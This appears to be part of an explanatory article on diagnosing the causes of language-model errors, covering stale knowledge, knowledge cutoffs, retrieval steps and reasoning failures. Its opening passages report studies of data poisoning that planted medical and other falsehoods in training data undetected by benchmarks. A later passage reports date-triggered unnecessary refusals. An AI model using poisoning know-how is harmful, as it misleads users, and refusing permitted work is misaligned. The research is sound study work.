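Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by putting false text directly into a model's training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues did this with medical misinformation in a *Nature Medicine* paper, which the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

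The percentage of planted text sounds tiny partly because it is measured against all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. The planted articles made up a much larger share of the text about vaccines, and that share probably matters more. The effect was also modest. More worryingly, NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research team works, reports that common medical benchmarks could not detect the corrupted models. A model can therefore pass standard tests while repeating dangerous inherited errors.

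Training on more text that asserts a falsehood can make a model use the falsehood as well as repeat it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, each on 10,000 artificial documents that presented one false fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The copies then did tasks that depended only indirectly on the fact, such as fixing computer code or estimating a quantity several steps removed from it. They often worked from the false fact without questioning it, and they invented details to support it.

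The source of an inherited error can be hard to find because the false answer may not appear in the training text. Suppose a model was trained on many articles that wrongly name Anna Brandt as director of the Harwick Museum. If asked who approved the museum's latest exhibition, it may answer "Brandt", although no article mentions the exhibition. Correcting the articles would remove this false answer, so it counts as an inherited error under the counterfactual test.

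Planting a falsehood can also do wider damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that the copies lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. The planted documents may therefore contribute to such a model's mistakes on subjects they never mention.

### When the training text contains both the truth and the error

Most misconceptions appear online alongside corrections. In the simplest case, a model learns the proportions. If seven in ten relevant sentences name Joseph Keane as the museum's director and three name Brandt, the best prediction of the next name is 70% Keane and 30% Brandt. Software that always takes the most probable token will answer "Keane" every time, while software that samples according to these probabilities will answer "Brandt" about three times in ten. The question's wording can shift these odds, for instance if it resembles the pages that contain the mistake.

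Churina and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that had already finished their main training. They then trained these models further on mixtures of correct and incorrect text about 52 well-established facts, such as the cheetah being the fastest-running animal. In the incorrect text, a plausible error such as "tiger" replaced the right answer.

| False share of the further training text | Answers that gave the planted error |
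|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The error rate did not match the share of false text. One likely reason is that the models had already learned the right answers. Another is that roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither the truth nor the planted error, and this proportion changed little as the share of false text rose. The planted errors mostly replaced correct answers rather than making the models undecided. Larger models were not safer, and the largest had the highest error rate, about 64%.

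A model's preference also typically flipped suddenly, after staying stable for a long stretch of training. With only false text, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens, a short book's worth. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although one might expect wide repetition to protect them. These results may not carry over to ordinary training, where the 52 facts would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences and the falsehoods would not all come at the end.

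Counting true and false documents is difficult because a correction often repeats the error. Snoswell and colleagues note that filtering out every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove their article explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

### Why a match can be a coincidence

A model might give the same false answer as a training document without having learned it there. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied how users could plant falsehoods in a chatbot through their feedback. A model with no planted data already agreed with the planted behaviour 34% of the time, which the paper attributes to small models' tendency to make things up when a question is ambiguous. After planting, agreement reached 80.7% in a test with false news headlines. Someone who saw only the later answers might attribute all of them to the planted data.

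A match between a model's wrong answer and an error in its training text is stronger evidence of inherited error when more wrong answers are plausible. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking inherited error and fabrication are equally likely, and assumes that a model which had learned the error would always repeat it. If a guessing model would give the same wrong answer one time in four, a match raises the probability of inherited error from 50% to 80%. If the answer is a birthday that a model would guess one time in 365, the probability rises to 99.7%. In practice, models guess some dates more often than others, so a match on 1 January would be weaker evidence than a match on 17 March.

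People and models can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Someone might write on a web page that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is the country's best-known city. A model might give the same answer because "Sydney" appears so often near "Australia" in its training text. Removing the page from that text would then not change the answer. If an AI wrote the page, the error may have passed from the model to the page, so an investigator needs to check that the page is older than the model.

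Completely invented facts largely avoid these problems, because a model can get them only from its training text. *Gaperon* added 130 made-up knowledge entries to the training data of its open models, the largest of which has 24 billion parameters, and reserved them for future research on how misinformation spreads.

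## When is a wrong answer out of date?

A wrong answer is out of date if it was true at some earlier date. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) defines outdated answers this way and gives the example of a model, trained on text from before 2021, that names Donald Trump as the current US president instead of Joe Biden. That answer became correct again when Trump returned to office in January 2025, although the model's information was no newer.

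### Checking answers against a dated record

To apply the test to many answers, researchers need a record of when each one was true. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built such a record from Wikipedia tables. It contains 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and gives the start and end date of each answer.

Suppose someone asks a model in 2011 who the president of South Korea is. Zhao and colleagues score the current answer 1 and multiply that by 0.8 for each year an answer is out of date. Roh Moo-hyun left office in 2008, so his name scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

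| Answer given in 2011 | When it was true | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Myung-bak | 2008–2013 | 1.00 |
| Roh Moo-hyun | 2003–2008 | 0.51 |
| Kim Dae-jung | 1998–2003 | 0.17 |
| Lee Hoi-chang | Never (he ran and lost) | 0.50 |

The answer "Lee Hoi-chang" gets half marks because the scoring counts shared words, and he shares a surname with the president of the time. A stale answer and one that was never true can therefore score almost the same. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check whole names against the record.

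The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when each answer was scored against the year it fitted best. Much of the shortfall in the first score may therefore be due to old information. But the questions have nearly 16 different answers on average, so a guess has many chances to match one.

Asking a model the same question several times helps to identify guesses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. By contrast, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) found that a model gives outdated answers with high confidence and almost no inconsistency. One of its examples is the number of teams in the National Hockey League, which changed in 2021. Consistency can't distinguish stale knowledge from inherited error, though, because a model may repeat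 either one consistently.

The record can also be out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that about 75% of the questions about headquarters had stale answers. Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of the streaming company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019. A test based on that entry would mark Los Gatos right and San Jose wrong.

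### Why the stated cutoff misleads

Checking the record is still necessary when the developer states a knowledge cutoff, because a model's knowledge of a source can be older than that cutoff. If the Harwick Museum changed directors in 2024 and the stated cutoff is in 2025, the model may still name the previous director because its knowledge is stale. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches best.

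Cheng and colleagues estimate a model's effective cutoff using perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Training on a text lowers its perplexity. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each version's perplexity. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

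Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, best matched the Wikipedia of that month, as expected. The RedPajama models best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

The RedPajama data is public, so the researchers could look for the reason. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose new releases include a lot of old material. A release from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles that go back to 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies with small differences, such as in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, old versions of an article outnumber the current one.

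Comparing the two versions of the Pythia models comes close to a counterfactual test. One was trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile without duplicates. The Pile's creators had deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia three times. Removing the extra copies moved the effective cutoff earlier, because older versions of Wikipedia articles in the web pages then made up a larger share of the training data.

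The same could happen with the museum. Pages naming Anna Brandt may have accumulated for years, so they could far outnumber those naming Joseph Keane even if the training text runs well into 2025.

### Measurements on newer models

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Researchers therefore ask models about facts with known dates and look for the date after which accuracy drops. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 facts about US prices, interest rates and other financial data. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results and uses 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US finance up to September 2026.

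| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2024 | News, Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News, Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 | News, Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Finance, Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Finance, Qian and colleagues |
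| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Finance, Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Finance, Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Finance, Li and colleagues |

The dates from Li and colleagues mark the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level, but the decline can begin much earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before the date in the table.

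Llama 3.3's two results are more than two years apart. About ten outlets reported each event in the news questions, while far fewer pages probably repeat a given month's exchange rate. An investigator therefore needs to know the model's effective cutoff for the subject of the false answer. Even within finance, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell to its low level in March 2026 for market movements but in August 2026 for economic data and policy.

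A model's knowledge can also fade in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025, but its average score on news questions fell from 1.25 to 0.93 out of 2 for events from February 2023 onward, and then to 0.05 for events from December 2024 onward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest the two drops may correspond to different phases of training.

A model may also know things from after its stated cutoff, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date and recommends using the release date as the firm limit. Developers also define cutoffs differently. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of its training data.

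Asking the model is no better. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

### Old facts, invented events and the wrong year

An outdated answer can look much like a fabricated one, but the question is often enough to tell them apart. A model asked "Who directs the museum?" may repeat the name of a former director. There is no earlier answer to "Who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024?", so if the model's training text ended before that day, a wrong name is probably a fabrication.

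Pęzik and colleagues told models not to speculate and to reply "I don't know" when necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after its measured cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and averaged 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

A model may also have learned the new fact but answer as if it were an earlier year. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions and answers. This raised the model's score on the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.4. The weights had not changed, so the model must already have stored some of the newer facts but failed to recall them earlier.

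Tuning the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers had a similar effect, raising the score to 27.9 with no date in the test questions. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the gains were no larger for questions that resembled the tuning examples. The tuning therefore seems to have changed which stored answer the model gave, rather than teaching it new ones. Tuning towards an earlier year, 2010, also raised the score on that year's answers, to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

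An investigator could ask who directs the museum "as of 2026". If the model now answers "Joseph Keane", it had probably stored his name. If it still answers "Anna Brandt", it may never have learned about Keane or may have failed to recall him.

Changing the date in a prompt can also alter answers that shouldn't depend on it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied the software that prepares prompts for many open models and automatically inserts today's date. They tested six models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 typically changed whether a model answered correctly on 6.6% of items. The investigator should therefore try several dates and include questions whose answers don't depend on the date.

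Telling a model an earlier date does not remove its later knowledge either. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict financial figures and told it to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but then picked the correct $55.51 from four options.

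This is compatible with the results for Llama 2, where the stated year determined which stored answer was right. Qian and colleagues' questions already named the month, so the right answer did not depend on the date.

A model's claim not to know a fact is weak evidence that it lacks that fact. When no date was stated, GPT-5 answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

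### Parts of a model that respond to dates

A model can have more than one "current year". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2024 there", and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. For 13 models that had not yet been tuned to answer questions, the implied present was on average within ten months of the end of the training text.

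Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.7 years on average for the same models. It placed two OLMo 2 models, whose training text ends in December 2023, in late 2018. The method measures which version of Wikipedia a model matches, so these gaps don't make it wrong. A model's use of tense can be up to date even when its facts are much older.

Instructions also affect the two kinds of "now" differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues tuned a small OLMo 2 model to use a year stated in its instructions. The model named that year as the current one in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7%. Among the other models they tested, the best result for tense was 53.3%. Putting a date in the prompt may therefore change only part of a model's behaviour.

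In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a language model that link a date to a fact. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" to examine attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. A few heads, which they call "temporal heads", mattered for facts that change over time but not for timeless ones.

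Switching off two such heads in a small version of Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer for changing facts from 29.7% to 25.6%. For timeless facts, the probability fell only from 61.8% to 61.7%. In Phi-3-mini, switching off one head lowered the probability for changing facts further, from 35.4% to 26.0%. The model more often favoured a president from the wrong year, especially around the changes of president in 2003 and 2008.

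This supports the view that a model can store several dated answers and fail to select the right one. But the test compared only names that had been correct at some point in the period, so any wrong choice had to be a name from another year. The modest drop for Llama 2 suggests that other components help select the date.

### Hard cases

Some old answers were disputed even when they were current. From January 2019, dozens of governments recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, while Nicolás Maduro controlled the country. If a model now names Guaidó as president, its answer is stale by a record of whom those governments recognised, but was never true by a record of who held power. The investigator has to choose which record to use before sorting the error.

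Changing standards cause a similar difficulty. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It gave advice based on older, higher US thresholds and did not mention that the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. A statement about the EU's legal limit can go out of date, but the toxicity of lead does not change. If a model wrongly says that this level is harmless, it is repeating a claim that was already false when someone wrote it, which makes the answer an inherited error.

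A model may also deny a recent event that a user shows it. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention unnecessary refusals as one harm of a model misjudging its cutoff date. Zahran and colleagues produced an extreme case by putting dates far from the model's cutoff in its prompt. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1's score on a test of general knowledge by 36.5 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the Llama models' losses mostly to refusals triggered by the date. Dates from 2024 to 2026 caused no statistically significant loss.

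A model may deny that an event has happened even when the prompt contains the correction. The denial passes the test for a stale answer because it was true before the event. But newer training text or better use of the prompt might have prevented the error, so under the counterfactual test, both stale knowledge and the failure to use the prompt can be causes.

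## When a system searches for documents, which step failed?

A search tool can supply facts newer than a model's training text, but it also adds steps where errors can occur. In the usual design, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system gives the model extracts from the retrieved documents to use in writing its answer, and many products add links to the sources.

### Six steps and their errors

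| Step | Error | How it could spoil an answer about the Harwick Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | Bad query | The query leaves out the name of the town |
| Finding documents | Missed document | The search returns an old staff page instead of the notice of Joseph Keane's appointment |
| Selecting passages | Bad extract | The software keeps a paragraph about Anna Brandt and drops the next one, which says that Keane took over |
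| Reading | Misreading | The extract says that Keane succeeded Brandt, and the model reverses the two |
| Writing | Unsupported statement | The extract names Keane, but the model writes the name it learned in training |
| Citing | Miscitation | The answer names Keane correctly but links to the café menu |

An error in any of the first four steps is a retrieval failure. In the writing step, a model may also fabricate a detail or reason badly from a passage it read correctly. A true answer can have a bad citation.

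One error can lead to another. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. When they asked one tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case. The search had found the wrong case, probably by matching the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The model then misread the case, suggesting that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, which was by Judge Brinkema.

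### The replacement test

An investigator who can rerun the system can apply the counterfactual test to these steps, keeping the question and instructions the same. One rerun replaces the retrieved extracts with a correct document. Another removes all documents, so the model has to answer from parametric knowledge.

| Answer with the correct document | Answer with no documents | Likely explanation of the original error |
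|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The retrieved text misled a model that could recall the answer |
| Right | Wrong | The search failed to supply a fact that the model lacked or could not recall |
| Wrong | Right | The model can recall the answer but misreads or misuses documents |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the document, reasoned badly from it or overrode it with parametric knowledge |

Running the same question without documents can also help trace the wrong answer. If the model still outputs "Brandt", the name was probably in its weights. If it outputs another name or no answer, "Brandt" probably came from the retrieved text.

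Each version needs many runs. Suppose the original system names Brandt in 90 of 100 runs, the version with the correct page in 3, and the version with no documents in 40. Retrieving the correct page would have prevented most of the errors, so retrieval failure is a cause. But the model often names Brandt even without documents, so the bad page made an existing error more frequent.

A right answer with the correct document shows that the model can use a good document. It is weak evidence about what caused the error, because the correct document would probably fix the answer whatever the cause, as typing the director's name into the chat would. A wrong answer is more informative, because the search no longer plays any part and the fault must come later. To separate the first three steps, the investigator can write a better query by hand, or pass the model a whole page instead of an extract,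 and rerun the system after each change. If the correct page was already among the original results, the model may have read it badly only because other pages surrounded it. The investigator can test this by adding those pages back.

Some questions have no correct document. No page lists Judge Wilgarten's opinions, so the system should answer that the judge does not seem to exist. Most users also can't run the full test. They can often switch search off, as one could to trace the bixonimania answers, but pasting a document into the chat is not the same as replacing a search result, because a model may give more weight to text from the user.

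### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters made similar claims for its tools. To check these claims, Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not choose questions the tools were known to fail. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by place or date, false premises and simple facts about cases. The researchers tested three products in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

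The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They then compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the product listed and coded the likely causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Share of those answers with each cause:* | | | |
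| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages for the causes add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is less impressive given that 62% of its answers were incomplete.

The products seem to fail at different steps. Lexis+ AI's most common problem was poor search results. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw's tool often found relevant material but misused it. It reported that the court in a case about the online game Second Life had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the game's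 operator. Magesh and colleagues call this a reasoning error, but it is a misreading in the six-step scheme, so their "reasoning" category is broader than misreasoning.

It can be hard to tell which step caused an error. Ask Practical Law AI wrongly answered that the "undue burden" standard still applied to state abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal. The model may have relied on older law from its training text, or the software may have passed it extracts that left out the reversal. In a pilot test, Lexis+ AI made the same mistake but cited a case that described the old standard, which suggests that the search failed. The same false answer can therefore come from different steps in different products.

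The replacement test could separate these explanations, but Magesh and colleagues could not run it. The products showed which documents they had retrieved but not which passages the model received. The researchers therefore call the causes they list likely explanations, and say they could not clearly identify a single point of failure for each error.

GPT-4, run on the same questions without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. This roughly approximates rerunning Westlaw's tool without documents, since that tool appeared to use GPT-4. Retrieval therefore probably prevented more errors than it caused, although the instructions and the exact model may also have differed.

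LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the error rates because the study tested earlier versions of the products. It also reports that a US appeals court, in an April 2026 decision, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The case shows that errors still occur, but a single case can't establish how often.

### News answers

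The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study of general chatbots, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use each broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

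Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They included links that did not support the claim, missing sources and claims about sources that nobody could verify. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. The two problems seem largely separate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three chatbots, but all four had significant inaccuracies in 18–22%.

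The EBU's press release (2025) lists both invented details and outdated information under the 20% figure, so the figure does not show how common each one is. The examples do show how the two differ.

In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. It cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, a Finnish broadcaster, which contains nothing about him. This looks like stale knowledge with an irrelevant citation. Copilot also named Francis as pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer. His death was probably too recent to be in the model's training text, so the date probably came from a web page. If so, the search found the right information and the model misused it.

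An old web page can also produce an outdated answer. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. This is more likely a retrieval failure than stale knowledge, because the model could have copied the claim from the article without having learned it in training.

Fabrication was easiest to identify in quotations, which journalists could compare with the cited page. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, it gave three faulty quotes. Two appear in none of the cited articles and seem to be fabricated. The third reworded a real quote from a BBC article, so the system had found the right page and introduced the error afterwards.

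Search may also make chatbots less likely to decline to answer. The EBU cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to live web search, which it thought had increased the number of false answers.

Companies have since replaced many of these models, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026. Newer tests measure somewhat different things. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than the search engines, while the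 AI summaries above search results did worse. These products differ in their models, searches and instructions, so the comparison can't show which step was responsible.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers presented outdated information as current. Repeating questions daily can help diagnose such errors. If an answer changes overnight but the fact and the model do not, the change probably comes from a different search result or random sampling.

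### When documents and memory disagree

A retrieved page can override a fact that the model would have recalled correctly. A model's recalled knowledge can also override what a document says. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They chose four ordinary business processes, such as handling a sales order, that models had probably learned about in training. They then wrote versions that contradicted the usual pattern by reversing the order of the steps or shuffling their names. In the reversed sales order, the company may confirm the order at the start, and the customer's first inquiry comes last.

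Ten models had to produce a formal diagram of each process from a written description or from an event log, which records steps in the order they happened. Kourani and colleagues measured whether the diagram was closer to the altered version they had supplied or to the standard process. Ten models, four processes and two altered versions of each process gave 80 conflicts for each combination of input type and prompt.

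| Input | Parametric knowledge won: ordinary prompt | Parametric knowledge won: prompt to ignore background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event log | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

These are only the clear cases, because the researchers did not count diagrams that barely resembled any version. Models followed their memory instead of the source less often when the source was an event log, perhaps because a log is less ambiguous than a description.

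A model that does the ordinary task well can be especially prone to this error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average similarity score for standard descriptions, 0.80 out of 1, but scored 0.33 for reversed descriptions and 0.11 for shuffled ones. The shuffled processes differed from the standard ones only in where the names appeared, so a more complicated structure cannot explain the drop to 0.11.

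A model might also treat a strange description as a mistake and correct it, which some users would want. The stricter prompt ruled this out, and the number of clear cases fell by half. It did not help every model, however, and Kimi K2's average score for reversed descriptions fell from 0.53 to 0.32. The experiment shows that parametric knowledge can override a document even when the instructions forbid it, but the rates may not apply to web search, where what the documents describe is usually more plausible.

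Some researchers look for the conflict inside the model by estimating how much an answer depends on the retrieved documents. *HART* (Liang, 2026) describes two methods for doing this, LUMINA and LRP4RAG. LRP4RAG uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the credit for an output among the input words. If a retrieved page about Keane received little credit for the answer "Brandt", the name probably came from the model's weights. This requires access to the model's internal computations, which the vendors of the legal tools did not provide.

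### How reliable are labels assigned afterwards?

Investigators who can't rerun a system have to judge the cause from the answer and its sources. If two people often label the same answer differently, the labels are of little use. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth evaluator grade 48 answers without seeing the first evaluator's grades. The two agreed on 41 answers (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.77.

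But the agreement figure covers only the graders' decisions about whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Causes are harder to judge because the evidence is incomplete and several labels can apply, so the table of causes rests on weaker evidence than the error rates. Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels were right, since two people who see the same misleading list of documents could make the same mistake.

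*HART* automates the labelling. Liang collected answers from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search to mark the false passages. AI models drafted the labels, and people corrected them in batches. If people changed too many labels in a batch, the process started again. This measures how often people overrule a machine's draft. It is a weaker check than having two people label independently, because a reviewer may accept a draft label that is plausible but wrong.

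Each false passage is labelled with one of five "error mechanisms": entity mismatch, overgeneralisation, reasoning failure, context leakage or "fabrication heuristic". There is no label for stale knowledge or inherited error, so a falsehood that a model copied from its training text must go under another label, and nothing in the passage itself would show that this had happened.

Liang trained a classifier to predict the mechanism from the false passage and the surrounding text, and it was right 83.3% of the time. But "fabrication heuristic" accounts for about 84% of the labels for both models. If the test cases had a similar mix, a program that always gave that label would do about as well, so the overall accuracy is no evidence that the classifier can tell mechanisms apart. Its accuracy on each of the rarer labels would be more informative.

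*HART* also searches nearly 35,000 documents for evidence about each false passage. For Qwen's answers, the first result matched the evidence in the dataset about 80% of the time. A document that contradicts a statement shows that the statement is false but not where the model got it, although Liang calls this search "causal tracing".

A full log gives a human or AI judge more evidence, especially when several AI agents pass work to one another and one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Even with a full log, the AI judges in *AgentHallu* had particular trouble with errors that began with a badly chosen query. An investigator can check a judge's verdict by correcting the step it blames and rerunning everything after it several times. If the error remains in most reruns, the judge has blamed the wrong step or missed a second fault.

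## Was the error in the facts or in the reasoning?

A system can give a false answer even when it has the right documents or needs none. The model may have used a wrong fact or combined correct facts badly. The *premise test*, which requires only a chat window, helps to separate these possibilities. The investigator asks the model for each fact separately, then supplies the correct facts and repeats the original question.

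### A two-step question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the director of the Harwick Museum was born, and it answers 1964. The director, Joseph Keane, was born in 1971. An investigator asks in one new chat who directs the museum, and in another when Joseph Keane was born. The chats have to be separate because a model's earlier answers become part of its input. In a third chat, the investigator states both facts and repeats the original question.

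| Both premises right when asked separately? | Right answer when both are supplied? | Likely explanation of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has both facts but failed to bring them together from memory |
| Yes | No | Misreasoning |
| No | Yes | A premise was missing, wrong or out of date |
| No | No | A bad premise and misreasoning together |

The wrong answer can help show whether the facts or the reasoning failed. If the model wrongly names Anna Brandt as director and answers 1964, the year Brandt was born, it reasoned correctly from a false premise. The investigator then has to find out whether that premise is stale, inherited or fabricated. The model may also have failed to recall the right name, since models can recall some facts only when the question is reworded or they reason first.

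Each question needs several runs, because a model can guess a premise correctly. It can also reach a right conclusion without using the premises. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because the actress's name often appears near it in training text. The researchers excluded questions that might allow this shortcut. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

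### Models that have both facts and still fail

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the premise test on a large scale. They built questions from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and scored each model only on questions for which it had learned every separate fact. They switched off written reasoning, so the models had to answer at once. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37–64% of the two-step questions right. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 sets of decoys, the same models got 100% right. Most of their two-step failures therefore fit the first row of the table.

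Supplying the facts helped less as the number of steps grew. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi got 81% of four-step questions right but 29% of six-step ones. No model working from memory got more than 12% right at four or more steps.

Smaller models can fail at two-step reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with eight billion weights, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, named which of the first three was born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the second three. No model was reliably more accurate than guessing, which would be right one time in three. This is misreasoning, because the prompt contained every fact needed for the answer.

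Stronger models do better from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("hops" are steps, and "CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning) reports that GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. The last two scores are from prompts that added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. The numbers contain no relevant facts, but they give the network more computation before it answers, so the additional right answers must have drawn on facts the models had already stored.

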